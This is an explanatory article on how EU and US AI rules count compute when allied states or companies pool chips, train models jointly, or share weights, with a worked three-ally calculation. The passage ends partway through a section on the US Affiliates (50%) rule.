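# How AI treaties and regulations should count computing power and models shared among allies

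## What a definition has to settle when AI resources are pooled

Governments that regulate advanced AI often use computing power, or *compute*, to decide which systems a rule covers. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A treaty could use a similar threshold to limit what states may build. These rules are easiest to apply when one company or one state owns the chips, trains the model and decides how to use it.

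States and companies can also combine their resources in a *pool*, or consortium, whose members share chips, train a model together or give one another access to one. Each member may stay below a *threshold* (the amount above which a rule applies) that the group exceeds, and no single member may control the result. The rule's drafters therefore have to specify which resources to add up and who is responsible for the total. States faced similar problems with nuclear forces under allied command, multinational peacekeeping and jointly owned uranium plants decades before the first AI laws.

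### Training, weights and chips

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the model processes large amounts of data and its parameters adapt. The final parameter values are the model's *weights*. Running the model, or inference, means using those weights to compute an answer to a query. The weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help.

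Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 NVIDIA H100 AI chips. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each can hold a copy and answer queries.

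Training on thousands of chips works only if the chips can exchange results quickly, so developers connect them into a *cluster*. In Meta's case, fast links joined the eight chips in each server, and a network joined the servers in one building into a cluster of 24,000 chips. Most proposals for regulating AI hardware are designed for a facility like this, but it may not remain typical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres "effectively act as one".

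The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Some rules use the rate of a chip or cluster, in FLOP per second, and others use the total for a training run, in FLOP. In Heim and Koessler's example, an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, has a rate of 312 trillion FLOP per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in one week. A limit on the rate applies to a cluster even while it is idle. A limit on the total applies only once somebody trains a model, and it treats a month-long run on a large cluster the same as a year-long run on a small one if both use the same total.

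### Compute as a proxy for capability

Regulators care about what a model can do and how much harm it could cause, but they can test for that only after the model exists, and the tests are hard to design. Compute can be estimated before training starts, because a developer has to plan a large run in advance. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data, and that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold doesn't affect small developers. They estimate that hiring the chips alone costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists three further reasons for states that want to limit one another to choose compute: large facilities are hard to hide, a supplier can deny chips to a buyer, and few firms make them.

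Training compute can serve as a proxy for risk because more of it tends to lower a model's loss, or its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is exact and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

The main weakness is that capability can rise while training compute stays the same or falls. Developers keep finding more efficient algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. They can also let a finished model work longer on each query. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, concludes that the correlation between the main phase of training and capability has weakened. It cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developer spent about 20% of its compute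 on a later phase that improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". In its hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can try many times. Even a tenfold reduction could move a model from above a threshold to well below it.

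Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, with the precautions required of a developer depending on tests of the model itself. Erben and colleagues likewise regard compute as the best proxy available before deployment, and would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is a good answer for a law that triggers scrutiny, because later tests can correct the filter's false alarms and the regulator can keep a separate power to pick up models the filter missed. It is weaker for a treaty that forbids training above a fixed total, because a state that stays under the limit has complied, whatever its model can do.

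According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold restrains dangerous AI only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. More efficient algorithms threaten the second condition. Pools threaten the first, because several clusters that each comply with the rules might together train a model that does not. Pools also raise the question of which party the total should count against, which would remain even with a better proxy and a perfectly accurate total.

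### Three kinds of pooling

Members of a pool may share chips. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking combines publicly owned supercomputers across its member states. A 2024 amendment let it set up "AI Factories", which offer this capacity to European users for training (*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Smaller arrangements are also common. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, found national supercomputing centres actively looking for model developers to work with. In these arrangements, the owner of the chips may never hold the model, and the developer may own no chips. A limit on hardware would then fall on a different party from a limit on models.

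In a joint training run, the members contribute to a single model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a partnership, led by the United States, in which allied states and companies would pool money and resources to build the infrastructure for frontier training runs. How they pool these resources affects how their chips are counted. If the partners pay for one new data centre, all the chips are in one place and may belong to one joint company. If each partner instead connects a cluster it already owns, each has a separate number of chips to report and can point out that its own number is small.

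Pooling can also begin after training, when the members share either the model's weights or access to it. An ally that receives a copy of the weights can run the model on its own chips, alter it and pass it on, and the giver has no technical means of taking it back. An ally with only access sends queries to someone else's servers, where the operator can record them, refuse them or end the service. Ansari separates the developer who trains a model from the deployer who runs it and the user who queries it, and in an alliance these could be three different states. Neither kind of sharing adds to the compute used in the original training run, so a rule that counts only training leaves both out.

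### Four questions for a rule on pools

The drafters of a rule first need to decide what to count. The *covered capability*, meaning whatever the rule limits, monitors or regulates, may be chips, training runs, models or the uses of a model. This choice affects what a state must declare. For example, a state that has lent its chips to an ally must still declare them if the rule counts chips by owner, but has nothing to declare if the rule counts models.

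A definition also needs an *aggregation rule*, which determines what to add together. It might add up the chips in one building, the chips of one owner, all the compute that went into one model, or the holdings of a whole alliance. Aggregation is difficult even within one company. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one larger model. Adding them gives 10^26 FLOP, but the combined model may be hardly more capable than its best part. They recommend counting only the largest part unless developers start to exploit the method, and they admit that a developer could hide compute that way.

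The definition also needs an *attribution rule* to determine which state, company or body is responsible for the pooled total. The regulator could assign the full total to a lead member, to the consortium as a legal person, or to every member, or it could assign each member a proportional share. Without this rule, the total could exceed the threshold without anyone having a duty to report it.

Many attribution rules depend on *control*, a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean the power to decide how to use a capability or the power to prevent its use. A partner with a veto has only the power to prevent use. *Custody* is the physical possession of chips, weights or weapons, and it differs from both kinds of control. A state that stores the weights may have promised not to use them without its partners' consent but may still be able to break that promise.

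### Three allies and one model

Suppose three allied states, A, B and C, own 3,000, 2,800 and 1,700 H100 chips. They connect their clusters and train one model for 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips used for multiple months, so this project is at the lower end of what its verification methods would cover.

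The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for the compute of a training run:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, and L is the length of the run in seconds. H is one chip's theoretical maximum rate in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that rate the chips achieve in practice, which is below 1 because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

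Ninety days are 90 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 7,776,000 seconds. The value of H is based on NVIDIA's listed rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. That rate assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros, and the University of Tübingen notes that the rate without it is half as large. H is therefore about 990 trillion, or 9.9 × 10^14, operations per second. This rate is a common unit for comparing chips, called the *H100-equivalent*. The example assumes that U is 40%, which is between the 43% Meta measured with 8,192 chips and the 38% it measured with 16,384.

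One chip therefore contributes 7.776 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP. Multiplying this by each ally's number of chips gives that ally's share. The table also shows a version of the project with five times as many chips, for comparison with a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 United States executive order, which Ansari lists as revoked, required developers to report models above that threshold.

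| | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips, larger version | Training compute, larger version (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 15,000 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| B | 2,800 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 14,000 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| C | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 8,500 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Pool | 7,500 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 37,500 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Each ally's share is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the pool's total is more than twice the threshold. The pool crosses it on the 39th day of training. In the larger version, each share is below 10^26 FLOP and the total is above it.

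Some of these results are firmer than others. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. If the pool's true total were 30% lower, it would still be about 1.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold, but A's own share would exceed the threshold if it were 30% higher. The larger pool passes 10^26 by only about 15%, so a fall in utilisation from 40% to 34% would bring it under. That could well happen, because chips at distant sites may wait longer for one another.

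The Commission allows a second method, which starts from the model. For many language models, the compute is roughly 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 250 billion parameters and 15.4 trillion tokens comes to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the pool's total. This formula has no term for chips, so it gives one figure for the model and cannot divide it among A, B and C. A member that wants to report only its own part would naturally choose the hardware formula, which allows a division by owner.

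Before the pool, only A had trained a model above the threshold. Its 3,000 chips can train one alone in about 98 days. B and C are new to this level of capability, which matters under any rule meant to stop a capability from spreading to more states. Only A stores the weights, and the members have agreed that a new use of the model needs the consent of A and one other member.

Any new use of the model needs the consent of A and at least one of B and C. A can therefore prevent a new use by itself, while B and C can do so only if both refuse. Control lies with A and B together, or with A and C together, if it means the power to decide, but A has it individually if it means the power to prevent. A also has custody, so it could run the model in breach of the agreement, which B and C could not do because they have no copy.

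A fourth ally, D, owns no chips and took no part in the training, but it may query the model. D's share of the compute is zero under either formula, yet its officials can use the model for as long as A's servers process their queries. Whether they need the members' consent depends on whether a query from D is a new use or part of one the members have already approved.

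## The EU AI Act: counting by model and naming one provider

The European Union's AI Act adds up all the compute that goes into a model, whoever owns the chips, and makes the model's *provider* responsible for it. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

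A, B and C therefore cannot split their 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP into three smaller reports. The regulator needs to know which of them is the provider, but it doesn't have to ask whether they are affiliates (companies under common ownership), as it might under United States law.

### From training compute to legal duties

A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and other developers can build it into their own products. No list of tasks could define this generality precisely, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use training compute as an indicator. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The category excludes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, but it includes a model below the threshold if its abilities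 are unusually broad. The three allies pass 10^23 FLOP in the first ten hours of their joint run.

The provider of such a model must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses a *systemic risk*, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The main test for systemic risk is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

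The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that the model will reach it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before they start a large run. A, B and C know from their plan that they will exceed the threshold, so their two weeks begin when they settle the plan, not when they cross the threshold on the 39th day of training.

A provider can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class. It considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and it expects the level of the most advanced models to rise over time. The three allies could point out that Meta already used about 3.8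 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

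The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content as a draft on 18 July 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates their formal adoption to November. Paragraph numbers in the July text are worth checking before citing, because three stray numbers appear to have shifted the later ones. The text refers to its test for modified models as paragraph 60, but the test is in paragraph 63.

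Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Providers still have two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which is based on the Act as of 27 July 2026. On 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began, the Commission gained the power to fine them. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

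### Who answers for a consortium

Paragraph 51 of the July guidelines covers a consortium that has several organisations develop a model for it and places the model on the market. The European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the consortium itself. The Commission will decide case by case and gives no criteria for the choice. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the answer depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements". This is a sensible reading, although the Commission's example does not mention contracts.

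A is the obvious coordinator for the three allies, since it owns the most chips and stores the weights. If they instead create a joint company to market the model, that company fits the definition of a provider in Article 3(3). The words "other body" in that definition may also cover a consortium that is not a legal person, though the Commission would then have to work out whom to fine. In each case, B and C have no duties as providers, even though they supply 60% of the compute.

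The notice may be due before training starts, but who counts as the provider depends on who places the model on the market. Allies that have not yet decided who will market their model could reach the deadline without a settled provider to send the notice. They could avoid this by naming a provider in the agreement that sets up the pool.

#### A coordinator without assets

Suppose the allies appoint a small foundation with no turnover as coordinator. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the foundation's maximum fine is €15 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, renting the chips for the joint run would cost about $16 million. The maximum fine is close to what the allies would have spent on compute, and the foundation may be unable to pay the fine.

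The guidelines do not specify whether the members would have to pay in the foundation's place. The Commission could treat the consortium as the provider instead, but this would help only if the consortium had assets of its own. The Commission's power to recall a model from the market is probably a better threat, because A, B and C would lose their European sales however little money the foundation had.

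#### A coordinator without custody

If B is the coordinator but A still stores the weights, B must protect a model on servers it does not run, and it can test the model only with A's cooperation. B also has to rely on A to carry out any recall the Commission orders. The definition of a provider does not require custody, so B has these duties even though A holds the weights.

B would need to get the necessary powers by contract, including access for testing and a right to have the model switched off. If A broke the contract, B would still answer to the Commission, and its only recourse would be a claim against A. That claim could be hard to enforce if A is a state outside the EU.

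#### OpenEuroLLM

The OpenEuroLLM project, which began in February 2025, is a real consortium of this kind. About 20 European universities, research institutes, companies and supercomputing centres are using EU funding to develop open language models together, and Charles University in Prague coordinates the project. They train the models on EuroHPC Joint Undertaking supercomputers. Some of the centres that host these machines, such as CSC in Finland and Cineca in Italy, are also partners in the project.

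Under the Commission's usual answer, the university would be the provider of a model that the consortium places on the market. However, the coordinator of an EU grant mainly handles reports and payments for the other partners. Its title does not show who trained a model or who can change it. EuroHPC would not become a provider merely by owning the chips. Hosting the finished model would not make a partner the provider either, since the Commission still regards a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository as the provider.

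The project's duties would depend heavily on the model's size. At the 40% utilisation assumed for A, B and C, 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours and 10^25 FLOP about 7 million. With 1,000 H100s, a publicly funded consortium can pass the first threshold in three days but would need more than nine months to pass the second.

Below 10^25 FLOP, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation, as long as the weights are public and nobody has to pay for it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, this exemption ends, and the university would have to keep assessing the risks of a model that anyone could have downloaded and altered.

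### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training phase, later fine-tuning and the generation of *synthetic data* (training data produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

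The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is not public, because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. A pool that publishes its synthetic data can therefore exclude the compute used to generate it from the total.

Developers can also *merge* models, for example by averaging their weights. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the merged weights, and it does the same when a developer starts training from existing weights. This rule is harder to evade than Erben and colleagues' proposal to count only the largest part, but it will sometimes cover a model that is less advanced than you would expect from its total compute. In that case, the provider can contest the presumption.

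In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a *parent* model. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent towards the new model's total, and it gives no reason for this exclusion. For a pool, the exclusion could leave out most of the compute the members have spent. The Commission also leaves out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and auxiliary models that only score another model's outputs during training.

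### The allies' model counted four ways

These rules give very different results for A, B and C depending on how they work together. The last two rows of the table assume that B and C are separate "downstream" actors when they modify the model.

| Project | Compute to compare (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training run | 2.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities |
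| Separate models, later merged | 2.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | The same presumption for the merged model |
| C distils the joint model | 5.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No presumption for C's new model |
| B modifies the joint model | 8.6 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | B becomes a provider |
| C modifies the joint model | 5.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | C normally does not become a provider |

#### Joint training and merging

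In the merger, each ally first trains its own model for 90 days. Each of the three models is below 10^25 FLOP, so an ally that markets its own model has only the ordinary duties. When the allies average the three sets of weights, the merged model's total is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the averaging takes hardly any computation. If they planned the merger from the start, they also knew then that the total would exceed the threshold.

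Training separately therefore gives A, B and C no advantage in the count. It does spare them the constant communication between sites that joint training normally requires. But averaging works poorly for models that started from different random weights, so the allies would have to coordinate their training in advance.

#### Distillation by C

C could use the joint model to write training text for a smaller model of its own. Training the smaller model for ninety days on C's 1,700 chips would take 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter of the joint model, compared with six per parameter in the Commission's formula for training. If the joint model has 250 billion parameters, generating a trillion tokens privately would add 5 × 10^23 FLOP and bring C's total to 5.7 × 10^24.

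C would have to generate about 9.5 trillion tokens before its total reached 10^25 FLOP. If C published the text, it would not have to count the compute used to generate it. Either way, C's total excludes the 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent, although the new model may retain much of the parent's ability.

The result could change if A were the provider of the joint model and did the same work. In paragraph 23, the Commission treats later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It mentions distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. A's smaller model could then keep the original's systemic-risk status, while C's identical model would be a new model with its own count.

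The Commission can still designate C's model if it proves advanced enough, because Article 51 applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, and compute creates only a presumption of them. At present, however, only the compute thresholds trigger a duty to notify, so the Commission would have to discover C's model itself or learn of it from the scientific panel.

#### Modification by B or C

An ally might instead continue training the joint model. Under the guidelines, a downstream actor becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

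One third of the joint run is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If B trains the model on its 2,800 chips for another 90 days, it uses 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37% of the original total. Because this is more than a third, B becomes a provider. B's documentation and summary of training content need to cover only the modification. Because the original model posed a systemic risk, the Act presumes that B's version also has high-impact capabilities, and B must notify the Commission.

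C uses 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time, which is 23%, and would pass one third after 133 days. In its paragraphs on modification, the Commission does not explain whether several shorter modifications add up, so C might stay below the threshold by stopping after 90 days and starting another modification later. B's result is also somewhat uncertain, because it exceeds the threshold by only 12%. B's estimate could fall below one third and still be within the 30% error that the Commission accepts.

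If a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider with a copy of the weights and C's 1,700 chips could become a provider under this threshold. C would not, because it took part in the joint run and knows the total compute.

The one-third test is a weak guide to risk. The Commission defends it by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Yet the later phase that improved DeepSeek-R1 so much took well under one third of the model's compute. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Since one third is only an indication, the Commission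 could still find that C's smaller modification made a significant change, but C would have no simple number to check beforehand.

### Whether a member is a downstream actor

The calculations for B and C assume that both are downstream actors. In paragraph 60, the European Commission describes such an actor as separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. *General-purpose AI models*, an overview by the law firm CMS, adds that the actor adapts a model already on the market. On that reading, B cannot be a downstream actor if it modifies the joint model before release.

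After release, whether the one-third test applies to a member that modifies the model depends partly on who the original provider is. If A is the provider and B modifies the model for its own use, the test applies because B is distinct from A. If the consortium is the provider, B is one of its members but still a separate state that may be acting without the others' approval, so membership alone doesn't show that B is acting on the consortium's behalf.

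If B does act for the provider, its work is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third test does not apply. B's 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP would raise the model's total to about 3.2 × 10^25, and the original provider would have to keep its risk assessment up to date. B would not become a new provider, however much compute it used. The allies could therefore influence the result by describing B's work as a joint project or as B's own.

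In a footnote to paragraph 60, the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. It gives the example of fine-tuning through an *API*, an interface that lets a customer use or adjust a model on someone else's servers. If B sends its training data to A through such an interface, A still controls the weights, and the Commission might regard A as the modifier. If A gives B a copy to train on B's own chips, B looks much more like a downstream actor.

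The footnote does not define control. A has custody of the original weights and could prevent B's modification by refusing to run it, but may have no say over the data or the purpose, which B chooses. The pool's agreement requires joint consent to a new use, so the members who approved a modification could also share control over it. The Commission's examples do not cover shared control of the weights.

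### Defence projects and models outside the market

Many pools shared by allied states would have military purposes. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A civilian ministry's use of the same system would not qualify for this exclusion.

It is less clear whether this exclusion extends to models. An AI system is the working product, and a model may be one part of it. In Osborne Clarke's copy, the military exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the exclusions for scientific research and for development before release mention both systems and models. On a strict reading, the Act would not cover a military planning tool but would cover the general-purpose model inside it. The first part of Article 2(3) supports the opposite reading, because it preserves the member states'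 powers over national security whatever type of body they entrust with the work. That part would probably protect an EU government that trains a model for its own forces, but it does not cover the powers of an ally outside the EU.

Many state pools may avoid the provider's duties without relying on the military exclusion. Those duties apply to a general-purpose model only when someone places it on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. If D is an EU member state and A lets D's officials query the model under an alliance agreement, A could argue that it is not acting commercially. OpenEuroLLM's partners might say the same of a publicly funded research release, although the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

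The Act can cover a model that is only used in-house. The Commission's examples include internal uses that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If A is an EU member state and its tax authority uses the joint model to assess residents, the Commission could treat the model as being on the market. A model that A, B and C use only to plan military logistics is unlikely to count as being on the market.

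Article 2(8) also excludes research and development on a model before its release. A pool that plans to market its model still has to notify the Commission early, but a pool that never intends to do so may have no provider. That limit is reasonable for a law about products in the European market, but treaty drafters who borrowed the Act's definition of a provider would need to remove the market requirement. Otherwise, several governments could train a model of any size together without any of them having to report it.

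## United States law: counting by company and ownership

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the developers of the most advanced models, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts who abroad may buy or use advanced American AI chips. These rules often depend on who owns a company or where it has its headquarters. These facts can determine a pool's duties under American law, although the EU can ignore them when it adds up the compute in a consortium's model.

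### Three state laws with one threshold

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A *frontier developer* is a person who trained such a model. A *large frontier developer* is one that also meets a revenue test, and it has further duties.

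The table's wording on developers comes from summaries of the three laws in National Law Review, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
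| Who is a developer | Those who "train or initiate training" | "a person who has trained" the model | "anyone who trains" the model |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Affiliates' revenue | Included | Included | Included |
| Distinctive provision | No exemption for universities | Universities exempt for academic research | Annual independent audits of large developers |

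The total includes later work on the model. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois total covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same rule in New York.

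In the larger version of the example, A, B and C use about 4.6, 4.3 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Their model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model in all three states. California's definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. None of the three allies has done so on its own. On a literal reading, the model therefore has no frontier developer in California, unless the pool itself counts as a person.

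The shorter definitions in the summaries for New York and Illinois could cover all three allies, since each helped train the model. But both states borrowed heavily from California, and their courts could well reach the same result. It would matter little if the allies' companies were affiliates, because the three laws add affiliates together only for the revenue test, not for compute.

The allies might also train the model in turns. A trains it for 90 days and passes the weights to B, which trains it for another 90 days and passes them to C. Training has used 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP when C begins, and the total passes 10^26 on the 37th day of C's turn. If the law counts all the computing power used to train the model, C becomes a frontier developer although it contributed the least. None of the three becomes one if the law counts only what each person used.

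MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's original text also required a model to cost more than $100 million in compute, and that the amendment removed this condition. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, the larger joint run costs about $81 million, so the original law would not have covered it.

### Joint companies, contractors and governments

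The allies could set up a joint company that rents their chips and trains the model. That company would itself have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would be a frontier developer in all three states. In New York, for example, it would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model.

A new joint company had no revenue in the previous year, so whether it is a *large* frontier developer depends on its owners' revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a company's affiliates as those "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it, even through intermediaries. If ownership is proportional to each member's chips, A owns 40% of the joint company, B 37% and C 23%, so none has a majority. A can block decisions but needs B or C to make them, and this veto probably doesn't amount to "controlling" the company. In that case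 none of the owners is an affiliate, their revenue doesn't count, and the company escapes the audits in Illinois. A could not rely on this, though, because Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates may include major investors.

A contractor's legal position depends on the work it does. A company that the allies hire to design and run the training has "trained" the model in the ordinary sense, and California's phrase "initiate training" could also cover the client who ordered the work. A company that only supplies the chips has a better argument that it is not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host, license or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. The owner of a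 rented cluster could make a similar argument.

Probably none of the three laws covers governments acting in their own name. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes sovereign governments, and a US state has little power to regulate a federal agency or a foreign ministry of defence. A government-owned company, however, can count as a person. New York also exempts by name the Empire AI Consortium, through which universities in the state share a computing centre.

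Being based abroad offers a developer less protection. Crowell & Moring reads the three laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A foreign joint company that sold its model to Californians would fall under SB 53, but one that trained its model only for its members' armed forces might not.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: limits by country and headquarters

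Export controls apply earlier, when a supplier ships the chips. BIS measures chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840.

In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for favoured buyers. A buyer's treatment depended on where the chips would go, where the buyer had its headquarters and where its *ultimate parent* (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) was based. A firm from an unfavoured country therefore could not get better terms by opening a subsidiary in a favoured one.

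Eighteen close allies of the United States were in the most favoured group. Buyers there could receive chips without a licence if their headquarters and ultimate parents were also in the group. China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo had almost no prospect of a licence. Most of the world was in between, with these limits:

| Buyer or operator | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
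|---|---|---|
| All ordinary buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| Small orders by one buyer in a year, outside the country limit | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Approved operator based outside the allied group, by the end of 2027 | About 5 billion TPP | 320,000 |
| Approved operator based in the United States or an allied country | 7% of its AI compute in any one country, 25% in all of them | Depends on its size |

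A government that signed an agreement with Washington could have doubled its country's limit to about 100,000 chips.

The country limit applied to each country separately, not to an alliance's combined holdings. If A, B and C had all been in the middle group, each could have bought 50,000 H100s, and the three could have connected their chips. Running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, 150,000 H100s perform about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule would still have restricted sharing the resulting model, because it required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

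The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with paperwork and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS formally ended the rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts that BIS removed. An American developer that shares weights with an ally no longer faces that licence requirement, although other export controls may apply.

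### The 50% rule: adding up the owners

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. Until September 2025, a subsidiary of a listed company could buy freely if it was not on the list itself. BIS then issued the Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Listed parties include those on the Entity List, military end users and some parties under sanctions.

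The rule adds their stakes together. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) describes the test as ownership of 50% or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate". The table compares this test with one that looks for a single majority owner. In each row, unlisted investors own the rest of the company.

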